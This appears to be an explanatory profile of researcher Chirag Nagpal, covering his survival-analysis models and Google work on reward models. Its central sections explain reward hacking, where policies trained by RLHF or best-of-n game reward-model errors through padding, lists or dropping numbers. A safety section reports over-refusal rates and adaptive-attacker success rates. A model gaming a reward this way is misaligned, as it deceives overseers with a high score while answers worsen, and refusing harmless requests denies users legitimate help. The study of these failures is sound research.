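# Chirag Nagpal: from survival analysis at Carnegie Mellon to reward models at Google

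## Who is Chirag Nagpal, and with whom has he worked?

Chirag Nagpal is an Indian machine learning researcher at Meta, where he works on training large language models to answer people safely. His doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University was on survival analysis, the statistics of how long it takes for an event such as death or relapse to occur. At Google, between 2023 and 2025, he turned to reward models. Developers train a reward model on human judgements so that it can score a language model's responses, then use the scores to train the language model. The scores contain errors, and much of Nagpal's work at Google concerned what happens when a language model learns to get high scores by exploiting them.

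As of April 2026, Nagpal described himself as an AI research scientist at Meta Superintelligence Labs, which builds Meta's main AI models.

### Career

Nagpal studied computer engineering at the Army Institute of Technology in Pune from 2012 to 2016 and finished first in his class. He then spent seven years at Carnegie Mellon, earning a master's in language technologies in 2018 and a doctorate in 2023. His doctorate was in language and information technologies, though most of the research had little to do with language. He belonged to the university's Auton Lab, where Artur Dubrawski supervised him, and worked largely on medical data, on problems such as detecting haemorrhage and finding the coronary patients who benefit from a particular class of drug. His survival model Deep Survival Machines and the software package auton-survival date from these years.

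He worked elsewhere during the summers. At IBM in 2018 he worked with Kush Varshney on neural networks that estimate how a treatment's effect differs between patients, and the two later co-wrote a paper applying the idea to opioid prescribing. At JP Morgan in 2019 he looked for ways to correct bias in analysts' share forecasts. He then did two remote internships at Google, working on survival models at Google Brain in 2020 and, in 2022, on the fairness of risk scores that use whole-number points.

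Nagpal joined Google Research full time in spring 2023. In an early CV from his time there, he listed four projects, only one of which, "Ensembles for Large Language Model Alignment", was about reward models. Another was the safety and evaluation of MedPaLM, Google's medical language model. The other two were commercial: ranking on YouTube, and modelling the delay before an Android advert leads to a sale or an installation. Modelling that delay is effectively a survival analysis problem, because at any moment some of the people who saw the advert have not acted yet but still will.

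In later CVs, Nagpal describes his work at Google as research on aligning language models. He also makes two claims for which this report has no source other than the CV. He says he contributed to Gemini 2.5, Google's main model of 2025, which is a modest claim because so many people worked on it. He also says he built reinforcement learning recipes for alignment research on Gemma 2, a family of Google models with downloadable weights, and that more than 100 full-time employees used the recipes. They were "on-policy", meaning that the model learns from responses it has just produced.

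Nagpal moved to Meta in spring 2025, and his account of the job has changed since. In his first CV from Meta, he wrote that he was on the Llama team and had shipped reward models and reinforcement learning recipes for Llama 4 Scout and Maverick, but he did not mention safety. In his *Chirag Nagpal CV Sep 25* (2025), he said he was at Meta Superintelligence Labs and led "safety post-training" for the same models. Post-training is the stage after a model has learned to predict text, when developers shape how it answers. In his *Chirag Nagpal CV Nov 25* (2025), he added a list of launches, including generative reward models, which write out a judgement of a response, and the suppression of false refusals. In the April 2026 version, he also named two newer projects, Avocado and Mango.

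Avocado and Mango were internal names. Meta released Avocado as Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, after a team under Alexandr Wang had spent nine months building it, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026). Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* describes it as the first model in a new family. Mango became the image generator Muse Image, Quartz (2026) reported, citing CNBC.

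Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* credits two teams as authors on its title page and lists one person, Summer Yue, as the contact. This does little to settle what Nagpal did, so the claim that he had the leading role in safety post-training rests on his own word.

The report still shows what the work involves. A model has to refuse dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones that resemble them, and training that improves one tends to worsen the other. On BioTIER, a test of refusals in biology, the deployed Muse Spark refused 98.0% of requests, compared with 95.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 75.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, it wrongly refused 8.0%, about the same as GPT-5.4 and four times as many as Claude Opus 4.6. Automated attackers that adapted over several turns got past its safeguards 44.6% of the time,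 compared with 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. These results come from a whole organisation, and nobody outside Meta can tell how much any one person contributed to them.

Nagpal's home page and CVs are technical throughout and contain no statement of his views on AI risk or policy.

### Reward models in one example

Learning to predict text does not make a model a good assistant. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but people can say which of two answers is better. Developers collect many thousands of these choices by showing labellers pairs of responses to the same prompt. They then train a reward model to score responses, so that it tends to give higher scores to the ones people preferred.

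The usual link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that gives the probability that a person prefers response 1 to response 2 from the difference of their scores:

p = sigmoid(r1 − r2), where sigmoid(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Suppose the prompt asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. The reward model gives response A a score of 2 and response B a score of 1. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is 0.73, so the model predicts that 73% of labellers would choose A. Training adjusts the scores to minimise −log p, where p is the predicted probability of the labeller's choice. If a labeller picks A, the loss is 0.31 and the scores move a little further apart. If the labeller picks B, the loss is 1.31 and the push in the other direction is nearly three times as strong.

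Only the difference between scores matters here. Scores of 102 and 101 would fit the same choices just as well, so a score is informative only when compared with the score of another response to the same prompt.

Developers can use the scores in two main ways. The first is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Here the language model, which researchers in this field call the policy, goes through further training to raise its score, usually with a penalty for drifting from its starting point. The quantity to maximise is

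average score − β × KL(trained policy, starting policy)

KL divergence measures how far the trained policy has drifted from the original. It is the logarithm of how many times more probable each response has become, averaged over the responses that the trained policy gives, and it is zero when nothing has changed. The number β sets how heavily drift is penalized. For a fixed list of possible responses, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to its old probability times e^(score/β).

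The alternative, best-of-n, needs no further training of the policy. The system samples n responses, scores them and returns the highest-scoring one.

Now add a response C to the rice example. It is long, confident and neatly laid out, and its advice would give someone food poisoning. The labellers hardly ever saw anything like it, and the reward model wrongly gives it a 5. Its real worth is 0, while A and B deserve the scores they got. The starting policy produces A 50% of the time, B 49% and C only 1%. From those invented numbers the rest follows by arithmetic:

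| Method | A | B | C | Average score | Average real worth | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 50% | 49% | 1% | 1.54 | 1.49 | 0 |
| RLHF, β = 2 | 59% | 35% | 5% | 1.81 | 1.54 | 0.08 |
| RLHF, β = 1 | 57% | 20% | 23% | 2.48 | 1.34 | 0.61 |
| RLHF, β = 0.5 | 11% | 1% | 88% | 4.62 | 0.23 | 3.71 |
| Best of 4 | 90% | 6% | 4% | 2.06 | 1.86 | 0.46 |
| Best of 64 | 53% | 0% | 47% | 3.42 | 1.05 | 1.86 |

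Users are better off with a strong penalty or a small n. With a weak penalty or a large n, the score keeps climbing while the answers get worse, because the policy gets its high score from the one response that the reward model scores incorrectly. This is called reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting errors in the reward model instead of improving the response. Real developers have the score column but not the column next to it, so the problem is hard to notice as well as hard to fix.

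The penalty is also crude, because KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from its start but not whether the move was good. Sampling the best of 4 moves the policy further than RLHF with β = 2, yet it brings a much larger real gain.

### The collaborators

At Google, Nagpal has worked repeatedly with Jonathan Berant, Jacob Eisenstein, Alekh Agarwal, Ahmad Beirami, Alex D'Amour and Katherine Heller. Some or all of them co-wrote each of his six main papers on rewards.

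| Paper | Subject | First author | Which of the six signed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Helping or Herding?* (2024) | Combining several reward models into an ensemble | Jacob Eisenstein | All six |
| *Transforming and Combining Rewards* (2024) | Reshaping scores before training on them | Zihao Wang | Berant, Eisenstein, D'Amour |
| *Rewarding Progress* (2025) | Scoring the steps of a model's reasoning | Amrith Setlur | Berant, Eisenstein, Agarwal |
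| *Robust Preference Optimization Through Reward Model Distillation* (2025) | Training a policy to reproduce a reward model's preferences | Adam Fisch | Berant, Eisenstein, Agarwal, Beirami |
| *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-N Alignment Policy* (2025) | The mathematics of best-of-n | Ahmad Beirami | Berant, Eisenstein, Agarwal, Beirami, D'Amour |
| *InfAlign* (2025) | Training that allows for methods such as best-of-n being applied afterwards | Ananth Balashankar | Berant, Eisenstein, Beirami |

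Nagpal is not the first author of any of them. He is second author of the ensemble, transformation and reasoning papers, and second authors in this field usually do a large share of the work. His position on the best-of-n paper doesn't indicate how much he contributed, because the names after Beirami's are in alphabetical order. During his doctorate, by contrast, he was first author of Deep Survival Machines, auton-survival and most of his other survival papers. He did lead one published paper on reinforcement learning for language models, a 2025 study of speech recognition for people with disordered speech.

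Berant and Eisenstein co-wrote every paper in the table. Beirami's work was more mathematical. He led the best-of-n paper and is listed last on *InfAlign*, a position often reserved for a senior author. Agarwal worked on the ensembles, the scoring of reasoning steps, and the best-of-n theory.

Nagpal also worked with D'Amour, Heller and Sanmi Koyejo on how to interpret tests of an algorithm's fairness when researchers run them separately for different groups of people, according to the publication list at ML Anthology, an index of machine learning papers. Koyejo also co-wrote the paper on transforming rewards, and he is the only collaborator known to have followed Nagpal to his present employer, Meta. In June 2026, Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026) reported that Koyejo was joining Meta Superintelligence Labs with two other founders of Virtue AI, a company that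 makes security tools for AI systems.

Heller has the longest connection with him of anyone from Google. She co-wrote nine of the 17 entries in the same index, more than any other co-author, although several are workshop versions of a single paper. One of her papers with him is Deep Cox Mixtures, a survival model that Nagpal published in 2021, the year after his internship at Google Brain. She also sat on his thesis committee while holding posts at Google and Duke University. After he joined Google full time, she co-wrote the ensemble paper with him, and she is the only one of the six to have worked with him on both a survival paper and a reward paper.

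That link is between people and doesn't show that the methods are linked. Most of what Heller and Nagpal wrote together concerns fairness and personalised prediction, and *Deep Cox Mixtures* predates Nagpal's work on reward models by two years. Nagpal made the case for a mathematical connection on his own, in *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities* (2025), which he lists among his papers as an unpublished monograph.

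## What did his survival analysis contribute, and what does it say about reward models?

A medical study rarely lasts until every patient has died. When it ends, some patients are still alive and others have moved away, so the researchers know only that these people were alive at the last contact. Statisticians call such records censored, and survival analysis is largely about how to learn from them.

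Nagpal, Potosnak and Dubrawski (2022), in *auton-survival*, illustrate the problem with four patients. Two died, after one and four years, and two left the study alive, after two and three years. Estimating the chance of surviving more than three years from only the patients who died gives 50%, and treating the departures as deaths gives 25%. Both shortcuts make survival look too short. The standard method, the Kaplan-Meier estimate, calculates the share of patients still under observation who survived past each death, then multiplies these shares together. Only one death occurred within three years, when all four patients were still in the study, so the estimate is 75%. This method assumes that patients who leave have the same prospects as those who stay.

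The survival function S(t) is the probability that the event happens after time t. The hazard λ(t) = −d/dt log S(t) is the rate at which the event happens at time t among those it has not happened to yet. With a constant hazard of 0.1 a year, the chance of surviving five years is e^(−0.5), about 61%.

In 1972 the statistician David Cox proposed what is still probably the most popular model of how hazards differ between people:

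λ(t | x) = λ0(t) × e^(f(x))

Here x is what the researchers know about the patient, f(x) is a risk score, and λ0(t) is a baseline hazard that everyone shares. The model assumes proportional hazards, meaning that the ratio of two patients' hazards depends on their scores but not on t. When a patient dies, the probability that it was patient i is e^(f(xi)) divided by the sum of e^(f(xj)) over everyone who was still at risk. The baseline cancels, which makes the model easy to fit because nobody has to know the baseline's shape. With two patients at risk, the probability that patient 1 is the one who died is sigmoid(f(x1) − f(x2)), the same formula that reward models use for a pair of responses.

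A drawback of the Cox model is that its survival curves can never cross. A patient with a higher risk score always has a lower predicted chance of survival, at every point in time. Suppose an operation kills some patients in the first month and protects the rest for years, while a drug does neither. The operation's survival curve starts below the drug's and ends above it. A Cox model reduces this difference to one number, so the treatments may well look about equal.

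### Deep Survival Machines

Nagpal, Li and Dubrawski (2020), in *Deep Survival Machines*, gave up the Cox form altogether. Nagpal and Xinyu Li were equal first authors. Their model describes each patient's time of death as a blend of K standard distributions:

1. A neural network turns the patient's features into a list of numbers, called a representation.
2. From the representation, the model computes K weights that add up to 1.
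3. Each of the K distributions is a Weibull or a log-normal, two common shapes for waiting times. The representation also adjusts their parameters for each patient.
4. The patient's survival curve is the weighted average of the K curves.

One patient may have most of the weight on a distribution with many early deaths, while another may have most on a distribution with a slow decline, so their survival curves can cross.

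In training, a patient who died at time t contributes the log of the probability density at t, and a patient censored at t contributes the log of the probability of surviving beyond t. These logs contain a sum over the K distributions, so Nagpal and his coauthors maximise a simpler lower bound. They also multiply the censored part by ½, ¾ or 1 to limit bias from the long tails of survival times.

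The model can also handle competing risks. For example, a woman with breast cancer may die of heart disease first. Both risks share one representation, which is meant to help the network use what it learns about one risk to predict the other. Each risk has its own weights and distributions, and a death from the other cause counts as censoring.

Nagpal and his co-authors tested the model on SUPPORT, a study of 9,105 seriously ill hospital patients, and on METABRIC, a study of 1,904 breast cancer patients. They compared it with the ordinary Cox model and three other methods. DeepSurv replaces the Cox risk score with a neural network but keeps the assumption of proportional hazards, DeepHit divides time into intervals and predicts a probability for each, and random survival forests average many decision trees.

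The main measure was concordance, the share of patient pairs in which the model gives the higher risk to the one who died first. Guessing scores 0.5. Early, middle and late are the times by which 25%, 50% and 75% of the deaths had happened.

| Method | SUPPORT early | SUPPORT middle | SUPPORT late | METABRIC early | METABRIC middle | METABRIC late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cox | 0.794 | 0.756 | 0.733 | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.629 |
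| DeepSurv | 0.804 | 0.767 | 0.746 | 0.634 | 0.635 | 0.637 |
| DeepHit | 0.822 | 0.778 | 0.701 | 0.691 | 0.626 | 0.585 |
| Random survival forest | 0.830 | 0.779 | 0.729 | 0.713 | 0.673 | 0.644 |
| Deep Survival Machines | 0.832 | 0.788 | 0.750 | 0.720 | 0.676 | 0.652 |

Deep Survival Machines has the best figure in every column, though often by less than the margin of error. On SUPPORT, the forest is level with it early on and falls behind later, while DeepSurv starts behind and draws level later. On METABRIC, where the 90% intervals are mostly about ±0.01 or wider, the forest is within the margin of error throughout.

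Nagpal and his coauthors also present the model as robust to censoring. When they hid half of the known deaths in the SUPPORT training data, the model's late concordance fell from 0.750 to 0.735. But DeepSurv lost just as much and the forest slightly less, so the robustness seems to come more from the data than from the model.

For competing risks, they used data on 65,481 breast cancer patients from SEER, a US cancer registry. For deaths from breast cancer, Deep Survival Machines and DeepHit scored almost the same (0.840 and 0.838 at the late horizon), ahead of a Cox model at 0.827. For deaths from cardiovascular disease, which were much rarer, the Cox model did about as well as the other two.

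In a separate test, Nagpal and his coauthors examined whether a representation learned for one risk helps predict another. They simulated 30,000 patients with two kinds of event, trained each network on the first kind and fed its representation to a Cox model that predicted the second. Concordance was 0.772 for Deep Survival Machines, 0.769 for DeepHit and 0.699 for DeepSurv. The intervals for the first two overlap. The simulation also gave both events a common cause, which guaranteed that some information about one would be useful for predicting the other.

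The tuning favoured the new model. Nagpal and colleagues searched over several settings for it, but they ran the Cox model on its defaults, took DeepSurv's settings from its authors' code, and limited the forests to shallow trees. A year later, in a paper on a different model, Nagpal compared Deep Survival Machines with the forests again, this time with more tuning of the forests and more patient features. The forests were slightly ahead on SUPPORT at all three horizons, again by less than the margin of error.

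Outside researchers have found that the tuning problem is general. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Flexible Survival Densities with Importance Sampling*, Ketenci, Bhave and colleagues (2023) simulated survival times with three peaks and fitted Deep Survival Machines to them four times. Depending on the run, it could get stuck on a poor solution. With DeepHit, the number of time intervals that ranked patients best was not the number that gave the best probabilities. The researchers were promoting their own method, which has fewer settings to tune, but they concede that a carefully tuned random survival forest does as well as most newer methods, or better. Ketenci later built the first part of a doctoral thesis, *Forecasting Tasks from Electronic Health Record Data* (2025), on the same problem. Forests remain a standard baseline. *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators*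 (2026) uses one in testing whether language models can predict how long cancer patients will live.

### Deep Cox Mixtures and auton-survival

In *Deep Cox Mixtures for Survival Regression* (2021), Nagpal, Steve Yadlowsky and colleagues combined several Cox models. They assumed that patients fall into a few hidden groups. Hazards are proportional within each group, but each group has its own baseline hazard, so survival curves from different groups can cross.

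With several baselines, the cancellation that simplifies the Cox model no longer works, so Nagpal and his co-authors alternate between two steps. First they estimate the probability that each patient belongs to each group, given what happened to the patient, and draw one group at random from those probabilities. Every patient then has a definite group, so they can fit a separate Cox model in each. This is a version of the expectation-maximisation algorithm with hard assignments.

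The aim was calibration, meaning that if a model gives a set of patients a 30% risk of death, about 30% of them should die. Concordance doesn't measure this, because it depends only on the order of the risks. On SEER, the average gap between predicted and actual survival at the late horizon was 1.0 percentage points for Deep Cox Mixtures, 2.6 for Deep Survival Machines and 7.2 for the ordinary Cox model. DeepSurv, which assumes proportional hazards, had a gap of 1.1 points.

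The tables don't really support the abstract's claim of "large gains in performance on the minority demographics". Among non-white patients in SEER, late concordance was 0.830, compared with 0.826 for DeepHit, and the calibration errors were practically the same. Both differences are near or below the standard error. Hiding race from the model had a more striking effect, raising calibration error for minority patients by about a fifth at the middle and late horizons.

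The Python package auton-survival combines these models with forests, Cox models and tools for estimating treatment effects and finding groups of patients with similar risks. Its interface resembles that of scikit-learn, a widely used machine learning library. Nagpal (2026) also lists a paper with Zander Keith and others that applies survival analysis outside medicine, to predict disruptions in fusion reactors.

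### Preferences as survival times

In *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities* (2025), Nagpal applies the Cox model to reward models. We can represent a rater's opinion of a response as a number, its utility, which varies from rater to rater. The rater prefers the response with the higher utility. If we treat utility as survival time, a response with a high hazard tends to "die" early, meaning its utility is low.

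If response A has a constant hazard of 1 and response B a constant hazard of 2, then while both survive, B is twice as likely as A to be the next to drop out. A therefore outlasts B with probability 2/(1 + 2), so raters prefer A two thirds of the time. The probability is still 2/3 if the hazards vary over time as λ0(u) and 2λ0(u), because the baseline λ0(u) cancels. The Bradley-Terry model gives the same probability if each response's score is minus the log of its hazard. With hazards of 1 and 2, the scores are 0 and −0.69, and sigmoid(0.69) is 2/3.

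Nagpal extends the argument to Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, which trains the policy on people's choices without a separate reward model. DPO also uses the Bradley-Terry formula. A response's score is a constant times the log of how many times more probable training has made that response.

He concludes that both methods depend on proportional hazards and will misjudge preferences where the assumption fails. His main worry is polarising subjects. Suppose every rater gives response B a 6 and response C a 4, while a response P on a contested question gets a 9 from half of them and a 1 from the other half. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to equal numbers of each comparison gives:

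| Comparison | Raters' actual choices | Bradley-Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| B preferred to P | 50% | 68% |
| P preferred to C | 50% | 68% |
| B preferred to C | 100% | 82% |

The model can't get all three comparisons right. If P has the same score as both B and C, then B and C must have equal scores, yet everyone prefers B to C.

Nagpal proposes also collecting absolute ratings, such as marks out of five. Ratings would show whether a winning response is good or merely less bad, and would let researchers estimate the baseline. If half of raters give the baseline response more than 3, then 71% would give more than 3 to a response with half the baseline's hazard, and 25% would do so for a response with double the baseline's hazard.

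This would be useful, but it doesn't solve the problem of polarised raters. It still assumes that each response's ratings follow the baseline's pattern, shifted up or down, and P's ratings don't. A mixture like Deep Cox Mixtures could represent a response that some people love and others hate. Nagpal doesn't suggest one here, and he reports no experiments.

### Does the argument hold?

Nagpal is right that proportional hazards lead to Bradley-Terry probabilities. The assumption isn't necessary, though he treats it as necessary without proving it. Let B's utility be a uniform random number between 0 and 1, and let A's be the larger of two such numbers. Each of the three draws is equally likely to be the highest, and two of them belong to A, so A wins with probability 2/3, as before. Yet the ratio of A's hazard to B's at utility u is 2u/(1 + u), which rises from 0 towards 1 as u increases.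 The same construction works for any number of responses. If each one's utility is the highest of w draws, with a different w for each, all the choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, but the hazards are not proportional.

A reward model can always fit the preference between two responses, even when their utility distributions cross, because any win rate between 0 and 1 corresponds to some difference in scores. Nagpal draws such a pair and writes that the model cannot recover the preference between them. But in the example above, P and B alone would fit perfectly, with equal scores. The problem arises when one set of scores has to explain several comparisons that are inconsistent with each other. A developer can check the choices for this inconsistency without knowing anything about hazards.

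Nagpal also presents the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings, as exactly the Cox model, but the two differ for lists of more than two items. Plackett-Luce chooses the best item, then the best of the rest, and so on. When utility replaces time, the Cox model starts from the other end and removes the item with the lowest utility first. With two items, this changes only the sign of the scores, because picking the winner also determines the loser.

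If one of ten responses beats each of the others two thirds of the time, and the other nine are equally good, it ranks first 18% of the time under Plackett-Luce and 28% of the time under the Cox model with utility as time. This difference seldom matters because most reward models learn from pairs, but anyone who trained on full rankings would have to choose between the two models.

The two models do match exactly if the best item counts as the first to "die". Statisticians have used this for decades. Allison and Christakis (1994), in *Logit Models for Sets of Ranked Items*, point out that researchers can fit rankings with ordinary software for proportional hazards. Their model, the exploded logit, is Plackett-Luce under another name. Betancourt (2025), in *The Exploded Logit Model*, also builds it from the best item down. Phil (2008), replying to another user of the statistics program Stata,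 recommends its Cox command for fitting rankings. Tan and Ning, in *rologit.coxph*, provide a function that does the same in the programming language R.

Nagpal calls the connection "relatively little known", which may be true among people who train language models. He adds the application to reward models and DPO, and a warning about polarised raters. The warning is sound, but it doesn't depend on the connection to hazards.

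### Responses that run out of room

Censoring applies more simply to the length of a language model's responses. A model's context window limits how many tokens, or pieces of text, the prompt and response can contain together, and a response that reaches the limit stops in the middle. Developers then know only that the full response would have been longer. In *Estimation of Language Model Generation Length* (2025), another unpublished monograph, Nagpal treats these responses as censored and applies the Kaplan-Meier estimate. Response lengths guide decisions in reinforcement learning and determine how much memory and computing a service needs.

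He tested the idea on a public set of chatbot conversations by pretending the window was 512 tokens. In reality, 49.1% of the responses were no longer than 256 tokens. On the training portion, leaving out the cut-off responses estimated this share at 60.1%, counting them as complete gave 52.7%, and Kaplan-Meier gave 48.0%. On the test portion, Kaplan-Meier was off by 2.5 percentage points, compared with 16.2 for leaving out the cut-off responses and 10.7 for counting them as complete.

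Kaplan-Meier works here because prompts differ in length, so responses are cut off at different points. If every response had the same limit, it would give the same result below that limit as counting cut-off responses as complete. It also assumes that the length of a prompt is unrelated to the length of the full answer, which is doubtful when long prompts ask for long answers. It can't estimate lengths beyond the longest ones observed, so the average length may remain unknown.

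Others have since used survival analysis on the same kind of data. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) treats correct and wrong answers as competing risks, and responses that hit the token limit as censored. *Survival-Guided Length Control for Efficient Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies a survival function to models that generate text by filling in a blank canvas. The method predicts the answer's length in advance, so the model doesn't have to process a full-size canvas for a short reply.

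## Can an ensemble of reward models prevent reward hacking?

An obvious defence against a faulty reward model is to train several and combine their scores. If one model overrates a bad answer and the others don't, the combined score should stay low. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested this in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) and found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't prevent it. Nagpal was one of four core contributors, with Eisenstein, Agarwal and Berant. The paper appeared at the Conference on Language Modeling in 2024.

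### Equally accurate models can behave differently

The research started from an idea in an earlier paper led by two of the co-authors, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on familiar data but behave differently on new data. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, which sets the random choices made in training. On ordinary photographs, average accuracy was 76%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies of the photographs, the average fell to 20% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A classifier's accuracy on the ordinary photographs barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

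Reward models are especially vulnerable to this problem because they learn from a fixed set of responses, while training a policy on their scores changes the responses they have to evaluate.

### Twenty-five reward models for each task

Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. Copies of the same size differed only in their random seed, which also determined the sample of web text each one learned from. The researchers then finetuned every copy five times with different seeds, giving 25 reward models for each task and size.

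"Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but do not Eliminate Reward Hacking" compares two kinds of ensemble, each with five members. The members of a pretrain ensemble come from five different pretraining runs, while those of a finetune ensemble share a pretraining run and differ only in the finetuning.

The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant, and summarising news articles without adding anything false. For the first two, the reward models learned from people's choices between two responses. For the news task, they learned from examples labelled by whether one text follows from another.

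The 25 models performed almost identically on familiar data. At 3 billion parameters, the Reddit models predicted people's choices 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The differences appeared when one model picked the best of 64 summaries and the others scored its pick. Selection raised the average score given by the picking model from 0.67 to 2.88. Models from the same pretraining run gave the picks an average of 2.63, and models from other runs gave them 2.35. About a quarter of the apparent gain therefore appeared only in the picking model's scores. A finetune ensemble would have missed half of that error, and the gap persisted in larger models.

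### Combining the scores

Only the differences between a reward model's scores for a prompt matter, so each model's scores can include an arbitrary constant. These constants can distort the result when scores from several models are combined. Suppose three models give response A scores of 11, 1 and 5, and response B scores of 10, 0 and 6. Two of the three score A higher, but B has the higher median, 6 to 5, because the third model's scores happen to lie in the middle. The minimum comes from the second model for both responses. Of the mean, median and minimum, only the mean avoids this problem, because a constant shifts it equally for every response.

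Eisenstein and colleagues solved this by adding a small penalty to the training loss, 0.01 × (r1 + r2)², where r1 and r2 are the scores of the two responses in a pair. This pulls the two scores towards opposite sides of zero, so all the models share roughly the same zero point. The news models didn't need this penalty because they were trained on absolute labels.

The researchers then compared four ways of combining the scores. The table applies each method to invented scores for the earlier question about how long cooked rice keeps. Response A is sound, C is the confident answer that would give someone food poisoning, and D is also bad.

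| Response | Five models' scores | Mean | Median | Mean minus standard deviation | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, sound | 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 | 2.0 | 2 | 1.4 | 1 |
| D, overrated by one model | 0, 0, 1, 1, 9 | 2.2 | 1 | −1.2 | 0 |
| C, overrated by all five | 4, 5, 5, 5, 6 | 5.0 | 5 | 4.4 | 4 |

The mean puts D above A because of a single score of 9. The three more cautious rules correct this, but every rule puts C first. (In a later paper, Nagpal and others handle very high scores differently, flattening them before adding them up.)

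### What the ensembles gained

The researchers used a larger T5 reward model as a judge. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge scored the new response above one from the starting policy. When 3-billion-parameter reward models were used to pick the best of 64 Reddit summaries, the win rate was 90% for pretrain ensembles and 87.3% for finetune ensembles, both using the mean score, and 85.3% for single models. The method of combining scores mattered less than the pretraining. Pretrain ensembles reached 88.3% even with the minimum score, which was the worst method.

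Model size mattered more than either. On the Reddit task, a single model with 3 billion parameters did slightly better than a pretrain ensemble of five models with 770 million each, which scored 85.0%, even though the ensemble had more parameters in total. The ensemble did better on the assistant task, scoring 79.2% to the single model's 77.9%. A developer with a fixed budget might therefore do about as well by training one bigger reward model.

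RLHF drives the policy much further from its start than best-of-n, and here the ensembles made a bigger difference. These are the judge's scores on the assistant task for policies trained with the smallest reward models, using the mean for the ensembles. As before, β is the weight of the penalty for drifting:

| β | Single model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
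| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With a strong penalty, the ensembles make little difference. As the penalty weakens, results get worse first with the single model and last with the pretrain ensemble. With 3-billion-parameter models, pretrain ensembles were still improving at the weakest penalty the researchers tried, 0.01.

The judge was trained on the same human choices as the reward models, so it could share their errors. As a check, Eisenstein and colleagues also used PaLM 2, a Google language model not trained on those choices, to compare responses in pairs. The ensembles also did better in this test, but it showed more reward hacking in RLHF, with win rates falling as the policies drifted further.

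### The hacks that survived

The researchers also looked at what the policies were writing. They found five habits that a pretrain ensemble did not prevent:

- On the assistant task, about half of the answers contained lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data.
- The Reddit summaries doubled in length, and the longest stretch of text they shared with the post doubled too.
- The news summaries became shorter and lost their numbers. A summary without figures can't get a figure wrong.

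The growth in length is the easiest to explain. In the preference data, people chose slightly longer summaries slightly more often. Five models trained on the same choices will all learn to score longer summaries higher, and the data contain few very long summaries from which they could learn where longer stops being better. Ensemble members tend to disagree near the boundary between good and bad responses. But the policy ends up far from the training data, where they can all extend the same pattern.

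The lists are more puzzling, because they were no more common among the preferred answers than the rejected ones. Only three of the five members pushed the share of lists to about 50% when used alone, yet the ensemble did too. A more cautious rule than the mean might have led to fewer lists, but the researchers tracked these habits only for the mean.

Later work supports the explanation that ensemble members agree too much on unfamiliar inputs. In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) finetuned five reward models from one Llama model and measured how much their scores differed. The five disagreed about as much on ordinary chat as on mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese, so their disagreement did not show which inputs were unfamiliar. However, this was a finetune ensemble, and a pretrain ensemble might do better.

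Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much shared errors reduce the benefit of an ensemble. If the errors of J models are equally large and have an average correlation of ρ, averaging the models is only as good as averaging J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, five models are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to just under two.

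Afrin and Shihab also prove that a shared error cannot be detected from the scores alone. If every model overrates lists by one point, the scores are the same as if lists really were one point better. Distinguishing the two cases requires evidence from outside the ensemble, such as human ratings or an exact check of the answer. A single outside judge isn't quite enough, because its own random errors look like an error shared by the whole ensemble. They therefore recommend two outside measures that work in different ways.

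### Why an earlier study was more optimistic

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reported in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, two months before *Helping or Herding?*, that ensembles practically eliminate the problem. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as a stand-in for human judgement. This model labelled the training data for much smaller reward models, mostly with 44 million parameters, and later scored the policies. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

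Coste and colleagues combined the scores of five reward models using a cautious rule, either the minimum or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. They saw no reward hacking, even when they took the best of 12,500 responses. The final score was about 30% higher than with single models, or 75% higher with the flipped labels. In reinforcement learning, a drift penalty of only 0.01 prevented hacking with an ensemble, while a single model required 0.2 and produced a worse policy.

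The members of their ensembles differed only in finetuning, and Eisenstein and colleagues found such ensembles to be weaker, so better ensembles can't explain the better results. The synthetic labels probably explain them, because flipping labels at random doesn't favour long answers over short ones, whereas people's mistakes can all favour the same kind of answer. If the 7-billion-parameter model overrated long answers, padding would also have counted as an improvement. The T5 judge in *Helping or Herding?* had much the same weakness, so it mattered that the researchers also counted lists, characters and numbers.

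The two studies also trained their policies differently. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy roughly to convergence at each penalty weight. Coste and colleagues measured their policies during training, when the policies may not yet have found all the errors they could exploit.

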